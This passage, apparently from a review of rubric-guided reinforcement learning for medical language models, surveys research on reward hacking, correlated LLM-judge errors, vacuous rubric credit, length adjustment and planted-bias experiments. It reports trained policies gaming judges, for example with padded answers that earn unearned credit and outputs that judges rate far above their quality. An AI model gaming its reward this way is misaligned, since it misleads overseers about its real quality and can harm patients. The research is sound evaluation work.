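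Some of the improvement was still worth having. About 6 of the 13.5 points the total score gained came from specific statements, and a model cannot make a required medical statement by changing its style alone. The trained model covered more medicine, which is consistent with its higher rating for completeness.

Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 questions at eight checkpoints to see what accompanied the extra coverage. They compared each question only with itself over time, because hard questions have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would confound a comparison between questions. As answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The added material seems to have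 been about as reliable as the rest, and the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Each error is still just as dangerous to a patient who acts on it, but the pattern points to excess length more than to a policy that has become less accurate.

### Missing criteria, or the way they add up?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics left important failures unspecified. They present this as plausible rather than proven because they did not test it by changing the rubrics and training again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a test and offers another explanation: adding up separate criteria lets easy points make up for a missed decision.

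The experiment trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical questions, with Doubao-mini as the training judge and three runs per setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the results two scores. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear. Ordinary rubric training of the 4B model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

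One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge found that the reply met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Changes to the reward before training gave these results for the 4B model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
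|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria added up, plus one about answering what the user asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions, plus that same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

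Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the method of adding up matters. Including one missing criterion, without changing that method, recovered 8.2 points. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation about equally well, although the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which partly guarantees its success. The combination in the last row recovered 17.1 points, or 61% of the loss. The two explanations are compatible, but even together they leave a substantial part of the loss unexplained.

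The length limit made answers 42% shorter on average but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. A strong penalty for drifting from the base model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than 2 points because the policy had learned little.

In a test on the untrained model's answers, adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining a medical term.

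### Whose preference counts?

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the conflict that Mahmoud and colleagues found "a clear sign of reward hacking". This is the natural reading, but it depends on the assumption that the verdict without the rubric is closer to true quality. Nobody has tested that directly, because no clinician compared the base model's answers with the trained model's.

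The judges without a rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This is sensible guidance for medical advice, but it favoured the base model because it also describes the difference between the trained and untrained answers. Some of the 78.4% may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions.

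Judges without a rubric also have their own preferences. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared the same pairs of answers from the untrained and trained 4B models. The table gives the share of clear verdicts that favored the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
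| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model. This supports the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues with a different policy, a different training judge and mostly different outside judges. In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model, even though it marked nearly all the answers it preferred as padded or repetitive when asked separately. It apparently gave more weight to their completeness than to their excess length, while GPT-5.6-luna did the reverse. A researcher who had used only one of these judges could have reported a great success or a clear failure, depending on which judge it was.

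The repeated runs also show that results can vary considerably by chance in training. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference for the untrained model had a standard deviation of 13.2 percentage points across three runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each of their settings only once, and their margins of error cover only the choice of test questions. Another run could have produced a figure noticeably different from 78.4%, although a 13-point drop would still leave the base model ahead.

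The loss of concision is the least disputed part of the result, but readers may differ most on whether it matters. A doctor reviewing a complicated case may want a longer answer that a frightened parent could not use. An extra wrong claim is bad for both, and whether a claim is wrong does not depend on a judge's taste. But Mahmoud and colleagues also used language models to rate factual correctness, so medical experts need to check the claims to test this part of the finding.

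## When do judges from different families share a mistake?

If GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all reject a criterion that the training judge passed, their verdicts count as three separate votes only if the judges err independently. If the same text misleads all of them, the second and third verdicts add little to the first.

### The arithmetic of agreement

If three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of texts and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of texts.

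Now suppose that 10% of the texts are misleading, such as fluent, well-organised discharge summaries with a wrong diagnosis, and that each judge gets 90% of these wrong and 12.2% of the other texts wrong. Each judge's overall error rate is still 20% (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.122 = 0.20), so testing the judges one at a time would show no difference. But all three are now wrong on 7.5% of texts (0.10 × 0.90³ + 0.90 × 0.122³), more than nine times as many as before.

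| | Independent mistakes | Some texts mislead every judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three wrong | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 10.9% |

When judges share mistakes, majority votes become slightly less reliable, and unanimous verdicts, which look safest, become much less reliable. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because a majority of a hundred such judges would still be wrong on nearly all the misleading texts, so its error rate could not fall much below 10%.

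If the mistakes of *n* judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ) independent votes, by a standard formula from survey statistics. In the example, φ is 0.34, so the three judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled. With the majority label taken as correct, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second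 set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "mistakes" may be defensible readings that the models share, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of them. On pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes, and on a test of choosing the better of two answers they were worth 2.0. People share mistakes too, though apparently less often. By a rough estimate, ten of the human annotators were worth 4 to 6 independent votes. All of these tasks have short, fixed answers, and nobody has published such a figure for judges of clinical notes.

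### Where the shared mistakes come from

Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and their developers tune them towards similar ideas of a good answer. Both are likely causes of shared mistakes, although it is hard to measure how much each contributes. The developer's name is a poor guide to which models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

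More capable judges may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more correlated between accurate models than between weak ones. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the original nine had been worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation, from 0.39 to 0.46.

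Models can share mistakes even on specialist questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The models were answering exam questions rather than judging answers, but a judge with the same misconception would probably accept the same wrong answer.

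Judges can also share a mistake because of what the evaluator gives them. If they all use the same rubric, they share its omissions, as the reversal in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel suggested. If they all read a discharge summary without the hospital record, none can detect that the summary omits the patient's penicillin allergy.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small judges, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, to accept or reject short factual claims without showing them the source passages. Some claims contained an altered number. Of the altered claims that GPT-4o could detect, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9%, about three times as many as expected if their mistakes were independent. When the judges also received each claim's source passage, they never unanimously accepted an altered claim.

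That check is easy, because an altered number directly contradicts its source. Zhou and Lin therefore repeated the test with 190 false scientific claims and the abstracts of the papers that refuted them. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of the claims without the abstracts and none with them. A panel of larger models did worse without the abstracts, unanimously accepting 21. The abstracts made the small judges' mistakes much rarer, but those mistakes were still correlated (0.11).

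To save effort, evaluators often send only disputed verdicts to a more careful check, which therefore cannot catch a mistake that all the judges share. When Zhou and Lin tried this on the altered numbers, the procedure accepted 20% of the false claims.

Source material has to be complete to be useful. When a simple keyword search supplied only one to three sentences from the scientific abstracts, the panel still rarely accepted false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 60% to about 30%. A source can also distract judges from contradictions within a claim. They accepted 14% of self-contradictory claims when they had a source and about 1% when they didn't, apparently because they checked each claim against the source and not for internal consistency. A judge comparing a discharge summary with the record might similarly miss that the summary lists a penicillin allergy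 and recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

### A high score that carried over to other judges

The comparisons so far used texts that nobody had optimised to please a judge. If training raised the share of misleading texts in the earlier example from 10% to 50%, all three judges would be wrong on 37% of the output.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with a design like that of Gao and colleagues. Their "gold" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and they treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these examples to serve as training judges. Some gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges explained their reasoning first and had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers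 then trained three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

With the non-reasoning judges, the training score rose to almost 9, but the gold judge's score eventually collapsed. Larger training judges only delayed the collapse, and neither a penalty for drifting from the starting policy nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's score kept rising along with the training score, so reasoning seemed to solve the problem.

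When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to produce text that the gold judge rated far above its quality. The high scores carried over to GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard, a public test with different requests and a different scoring method, GPT-4.1 preferred a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. That ranked the small model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, two much stronger models. The policies trained from two Qwen models did not do as well on this test, so high scores from one judge do not always carry over to another.

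The gold judge was a poor outside judge here because the training judges had learned from it. The reasoning judges had probably inherited some of its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited one judge also exploited the other. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the policies again scored well only with their training judge. Yet on a fixed set of answers, the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 without the written reasoning and 0.86 with it. Testing agreement this way was therefore almost no help in predicting how differently the policies would turn out.

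This does not explain GPT-4.1's scores, since GPT-4.1 trained none of the judges. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the result does not show how well the scores would have carried over to another developer's judge. It does limit what a second-judge check can prove, because scores that rise together under both judges may reflect better writing or a weakness the judges share.

### What an independent attempt at the answer changes

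In school mathematics, an answer key exposes mistakes that every judge shares. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer maths problems and judge its own answers without the key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer with little reasoning, so most of its answers were wrong. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

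The possible size of such an illusion follows from a short calculation:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of those accepted) − (share right × share of those rejected).

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is rarely wrong can gain little from a judge's mistakes. The limit here was 79 percentage points, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

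Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. The table shows how many wrong answers each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges in the last row had erred independently after training, they would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers. They accepted 55%, so correlation accounts for only 8 of those points. The panel failed mostly because training had produced wrong answers that each judge was likely to accept on its own. These figures come from one training run, but averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65%.

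Using the panel's unanimous approval as the reward made shared mistakes more common. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, which together accepted 73% of its wrong answers after training, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

A small change in procedure had a much larger effect than adding judges. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before scoring, the model still accepted 72% of the wrong answers after training. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%. Both tests used the same model and answers, and the answer under review was visible in both. Apparently, telling the model to solve the problem first was not enough to keep that answer from influencing its judgment.

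Committing to an answer helps because a judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason freely, so its rate of false acceptance should be at most about 7%. Rates far above that, such as 72%, show that the judge was not working independently. Zhou also hid the policy's answers from the judge and rewarded the policy when its answers matched the judge's. In tests, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

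The method depends on a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs an answer that can be matched, and a discharge summary has no single correct version. A judge could still list the allergies, changed medicines and follow-up appointments in the hospital record before seeing the summary, then check the summary against that list. This seems a natural extension, but Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work.

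### Can several judges give a better reward?

Judges might still be worth combining in training even though Zhou's panel failed as a reward, because there are better ways to combine them than requiring all to agree. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tried several with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, and measured the results on the English part of HealthBench. Scores here are in percent.

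Plain averaging of two judges' ratings did not beat training with the better judge alone. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as its only judge scored 29.6, and one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.8. Training on the average of their ratings gave 30.7. The best of the five single judges tested, GPT-4o-mini, gave 33.9.

Their method, RaRE, changes the average in two ways. It gives more weight to a confident judge. The weight is 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is calculated from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 2 and 4, their average ratings are 4 and 3, their variances are 0 and 1, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67, where a plain average would give 3.5.

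RaRE also drops disputed answers. In medicine, if two judges differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, it replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the answer. Dropping disputed answers raised the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's score from 30.7 to 34.7. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting alone gave 33.0 and dropping alone gave 29.5, both below the score with the better single judge. Using both methods raised the score to 36.4.

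That is 2.5 points above the best single judge. The margins of error do not overlap, but they cover the choice of questions and not chance in training, and each medical result appears to come from a single run. One comparison suggests that chance in training matters. On a sample of 1,000 questions, a looser threshold that dropped only 2% of the answers lowered the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's score from 31.4 to 27.3, whereas the chosen threshold dropped 5% and raised it to 33.0. It is hard to see why removing so few answers would lower the score that much.

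Dropping disputed answers mainly removes mistakes that only one judge makes. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers. One rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

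If both judges had missed the contradiction, the answer would have kept its high reward. In the example with misleading texts, the two judges disagree on 21% of texts, and dropping those texts reduces the error rate among the rest from 20% to 12%. If the judges' errors were independent, it would fall to 6%. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that biases shared by the judges remain. They also warn that the filter may discard answers in which only one judge flagged a safety problem, so the policy learns nothing from that judge's warning.

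The main evaluation of RaRE was not independent, because GPT-4o-mini graded the test answers and was also one of RaRE's two training judges. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, therefore also graded the same saved answers.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini (RaRE) | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 |
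| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini | 29.6 | 28.5 |

RaRE stayed first, and its lead over the best single judge slipped only from 2.5 to 2.3 points. The policies trained only with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while the one trained with DeepSeek lost 0.7. Some of the apparent gain from training with OpenAI's judges therefore seems to have depended on having an OpenAI model as the grader.

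This makes it unlikely that RaRE's advantage is specific to GPT-4o-mini's scoring. But GLM-5.3-Flash applied the same HealthBench criteria, with the same omissions, and may share some mistakes with the training judges. Only the result on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, did not depend on a judge. RaRE averaged 41.2% on it over five training runs and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that Liu, Harrington and colleagues describe as not statistically significant.

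## How can the effects of style and content be measured apart?

To find out whether style or content caused a gain in score, an evaluator can change only the style or only the facts of a text and see which edit changes the score. Adding more judges can show whether the gain carries over to them, but not what in the text caused it.

### A two-by-two comparison

Take the notes that the base model and the trained policy wrote for the same visit. Each has content, the set of claims it makes, and style, which covers wording, order, layout and tone. A rewriting model can put the base note's claims into the trained style, and the trained note's claims into the base style. Suppose a judge gives the four versions these average scores:

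| | Base style | Trained style |
|---|---|---|
| Base content | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Trained content | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Changing only the style adds 0.12, and changing only the content adds 0.05. Changing both adds 0.20, and the 0.03 beyond the sum of the two is the *interaction*.

Because of the interaction, the effect of content depends on the style. Content adds 0.05 in the base style and 0.08 in the trained style, or 25% to 40% of the whole gain. The interaction may reflect a real improvement, since a heading that marks an allergy helps only if the note records the allergy. It may also mean that the judge detects new facts only in a layout it scores highly.

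The comparison measures how much style and content each raised the judge's score, but not whether those increases were deserved. Some of the style changes behind the 0.12 increase may help a real reader, and some of the 0.05 increase for content may come from false claims.

The rewriting model also has its own style, which may raise or lower the judge's scores. All four versions should therefore go through it, including the base note, which is rewritten in its own style. If that rewrite alone raises the score from 0.50 to 0.54, 0.04 of any apparent style effect comes from the rewriter.

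### What a rewrite changes by accident

A rewriter that aims for a compact style may omit the patient's reaction to penicillin. One that copies a style with an "Allergies" heading may write "none known" under it when the original note didn't mention allergies. If the rewriter is given the trained note as its example of the trained style, it may also copy facts from that note, and the 0.12 for style would then include part of the content effect. Using an example note about a different patient avoids this last problem.

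A claim-by-claim comparison detects unintended changes in content. The evaluator lists the claims in the original and the rewrite, matches them, and counts how many were kept, altered, lost and added. Comparing only the totals can hide these changes. A rewrite with 19 claims may have kept 17 of the original's 20, changed "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia", lost two and added one. In a clinical note, "probable" is part of the claim because it affects what the next doctor should do.

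The evaluator can then repair the faulty rewrites or discard them. Discarding them skews the sample, because the notes whose style and content are hardest to separate will drop out most often, so the evaluator should report how many were discarded. A language model usually does the matching, and someone should check a sample of its work.

### Deleting what the rubric requires

The reverse test removes content and checks whether the judge still gives credit for it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call it *vacuous credit* when an answer gets a high mark on a criterion but entirely omits the information or action that the criterion requires. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether this depends on the region. One criterion is that the answer asks where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but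 the judge marks the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had passed during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two separate ways. One edit deleted everything that satisfied the criterion and left the generic statements. The other, a control, deleted generic statements and left the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit after each edit.

| Training judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
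|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that followed the criterion exactly would show 0% and 100%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the content the criterion requires lowered credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing filler did. If GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content, the first column overstates the problem, but incomplete deletions are unlikely to explain figures this high.

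In GRPO, one such mark can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first is 0.1 above the average, so training reinforces it. But if 0.2 of its reward is vacuous, its proper reward is 0.4, which is 0.03 below the corrected average, and training should discourage it.

However, a constant amount of vacuous credit would not make a policy appear to improve. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. An audit by a stronger model found vacuous credit throughout training. Vacuous credit is therefore a plausible cause of the growing gap, but the audit doesn't show how much of the gap it explains.

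In one method, the judge gives an answer three marks on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest mark becomes the score for that criterion. For instance, an answer that states the wrong sample size contains the required kind of information but does not satisfy the criterion.

They also reward the policy when a small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, can answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. They keep only questions that the reader gets wrong without that answer. A confident tone or neat headings should add little to this reward, but it doesn't penalize false claims that no question covers.

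On PubMedQA, a test on research abstracts that is scored against an answer key, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three policies. But other variants of GRPO achieved most of the same improvement. The full method led the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one training run per setting. This evidence that the remedy works is weaker than the deletion test's evidence that the problem exists.

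### Blank entries on a chest X-ray checklist

Changing the format of a text can alter how a judge measures progress, even when every positive finding stays the same. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe chest X-rays using a checklist of 12 possible findings, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Without seeing the image, a separate checking model then read the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence.

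Each sentence was paired with two X-rays whose labels differed only on the finding it described, so a checker should accept it for one and reject it for the other. The measure of success was the Youden index, which is the share of correct acceptances plus the share of correct rejections, minus 1. A checker that ignores the image scores zero.

The describing model often left findings unmentioned. During training, the software put the findings in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned one as absent before the checker read the list. In the main evaluation, the checkers read the lists as the model wrote them. The *format effect* is the gain from training measured on the lists as written, minus the gain measured on the same lists in the training format. The table gives both gains, in percentage points of the Youden index, for 237 pairs of X-rays.

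| Checker | As written | Training format | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 | −2.2 |
| MedGemma (outside checker) | 7.0 | 3.1 | +3.9 |

In a comparison they had specified in advance, Vosoughi and colleagues found that the two format effects differed by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). In a later analysis of 270 pairs from unseen patients, the difference was 7.7 points (2.8 to 12.8). In the first set, the difference between the two checkers' changes was statistically clear, but neither change was clear on its own.

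An evaluator who put the saved checklists in the training format would have found about twice as large a gain with the training checker as with the outside checker, and might have suspected judge-mimicry. When the same checklists were left as written, the gain was larger with the outside checker.

Most of the difference came from entering blanks as absent, which accounted for 4.6 points (0.7 to 8.6), while the fixed order accounted for 1.6 (−0.4 to 3.6). Entering a blank as absent adds content, because the model never stated, for example, "no pleural effusion". Eight checking models disagreed widely about what a blank means. When the checklist didn't mention a finding and the label said it was absent, they accepted a sentence saying it was absent in 1% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Entering the absences raised acceptance to at least 97% for all but one model, but it also raised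 acceptance to about 90% or more when the label said the finding was present.

A discharge summary with nothing under "Allergies" poses the same problem. Vosoughi and colleagues recommend giving every checker the same explicit rule for interpreting blanks. That may not be enough, though. Telling the checkers that an unlisted finding was absent still left a difference of 7.4 points (3.1 to 12.1) on the first set of pairs.

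The training seems to have taught the model something about the images. On 273 pairs from unseen patients, the gain was 11.8 points (5.2 to 18.6) with MedGemma and 12.6 (6.9 to 18.2) with a simple rule that compares the checklist's mark with the sentence. The researchers also shuffled the checklists among X-rays, within groups for the same finding and type of sentence, which keeps the style but breaks the link to the patient. Under the rule, the three trained models scored 13.9%, 12.2% and 7.6% with the right images, and none of 200 shuffles matched its model's score. The untrained model did no better than its shuffles. The same method could be used to test clinical notes. If a judge with access to the record scores a note about the wrong patient almost as highly as one about the right patient, it is mostly scoring style.

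By the study's own standard, the training was a trade-off, not a success. The study allowed false alarms (rejections of sentences that agree with the label) to rise by at most 5 points, and it could not establish that MedGemma's rise stayed within that limit. The labels came from software that reads report text, not from radiologists.

The 6.2-point difference may also be specific to this pair of checkers. Three general-purpose Gemma checkers differed from the training checker by only 0.3 to 1.5 points on the same pairs. A similar experiment with everyday photographs found no clear difference, −0.7 points (−2.1 to 0.7), but the models describing the photographs were right about 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

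### Adjusting the score for length

When rewriting the texts isn't possible, an evaluator can try to subtract the effect of style from the score, which is easiest for length. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the raw HealthBench score is the total points for the criteria an answer meets, including negative points for faults, divided by the maximum positive points. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria.

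HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians, therefore comes with a length adjustment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives it as

adjusted score = raw score − *c* × (length in characters − 2,000),

where *c* is 0.0000294. An extra 1,000 characters cost 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains. For HealthBench Hard, a more difficult selection from the original HealthBench, the report uses 0.0000784, so the same 1,000 characters cost 0.078.

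Adjusting scores for answer length can change which model looks better. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has a length-adjusted score of 0.253 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 0.412. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Using those lengths to undo the adjustment gives raw scores of about 0.417 for KMed-31B and 0.389 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so KMed-31B was ahead before the adjustment and far behind after it.

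The length adjustment can also reduce or reverse a deserved gain. If a policy adds a correct 1,000-character explanation that earns 2 of 40 available points, the raw score rises by 0.05, but the adjusted score rises by only 0.021 with the first value of *c* and falls by 0.028 with the second. If the explanation is useful but no criterion covers it, the raw score stays the same and the adjusted score falls.

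The value of *c* has a related weakness. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated its own penalty, 0.058 per 1,000 characters, by comparing answers at different levels of verbosity on the same cases with the same rubric. But longer answers usually also contain more content, so the estimate includes the value of that content as well as any preference for length, and subtracting the penalty removes both.

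*MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system that combines several AI agents, reports average rubric scores of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. It attributes the low scores to missing content. The penalty at 4,500 characters is 0.074, so the longer answers would still score much higher. The comparison is only suggestive, because the short and long answers may respond to different questions.

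Adjusting a trained policy's score for length is informative only if training changed the length of its responses. In *RSIMed*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose rare diseases and tested it on HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.5-Chat as the grader. The raw score rose from 0.363 to 0.376 and the length-adjusted score from 0.291 to 0.303, so nearly all of the gain remained after the adjustment.

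The gap between raw and adjusted scores implies that answers averaged about 4,500 characters both before and after training, so adjusting for length barely changed the gain. This rules out longer answers as the cause of the gain, but not a change in tone or layout. A gain of 0.012 on 525 tasks could also be chance. Another version of the model, trained on tasks that Kimi-K2.6 wrote, gained 0.003 in raw score and 0.007 after adjustment. The adjusted gain was larger, apparently because this version's answers became slightly shorter.

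Shorter answers can also mimic the judge's preferences. In Yang and colleagues' *Health-SCORE* experiments, training on their reusable criteria cut the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, but they warn that this does not rule out shortcuts.

### Checking claims against the record

An evaluator can use a fact check to measure content without deciding how much style is worth. The evaluator first lists the facts in the hospital record that a discharge summary should contain, then counts each summary's correct claims, false claims and missing facts.

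| | Correct | False | Missing | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 1 | 8 | 92% | 60% | 73% |
| Trained policy | 16 | 3 | 4 | 84% | 80% | 82% |

The harmonic mean rises by 9 percentage points even though the number of false claims triples. The claim-based reward of Jhaveri and colleagues, which is ten times this mean, would rise from 7.3 to 8.2. Whether the trained summary is better depends on which claims are involved, because a false statement about an allergy can matter more than four additional correct facts. A single score doesn't show this, just as it didn't show the extra false claims in the longer answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

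The evaluator also has to decide how to score claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. A check that penalises only contradictions can miss invented vital signs if they fall within the normal range. It is safer to count any unsupported statement about the patient as false, and to put general medical advice in a separate category because the record can't show whether that advice is correct.

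Style can still affect the counts. "Amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for seven days" may count as one claim in a sentence and as four in a bulleted list. If the evaluator lists the facts in the record before reading either summary, missing facts in both summaries are counted against the same total. There is no such list for false claims, so the evaluator needs to split both texts into claims by the same rules, and a reader should look at the errors themselves. The check still measures only agreement with the record, which may be wrong or leave out something the patient said.

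### Planting a known bias

All these tests try to uncover a bias of unknown size. Wang and colleagues instead built the bias themselves, so that they could watch a policy discover it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on this reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the bonus and the ordinary score separately, so they could see the bonus grow while the ordinary score stalled or fell. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step when both the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

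The eight runs covered the four features on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, and hacking appeared in six of them. The table shows the three HealthBench runs in which it appeared. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench.

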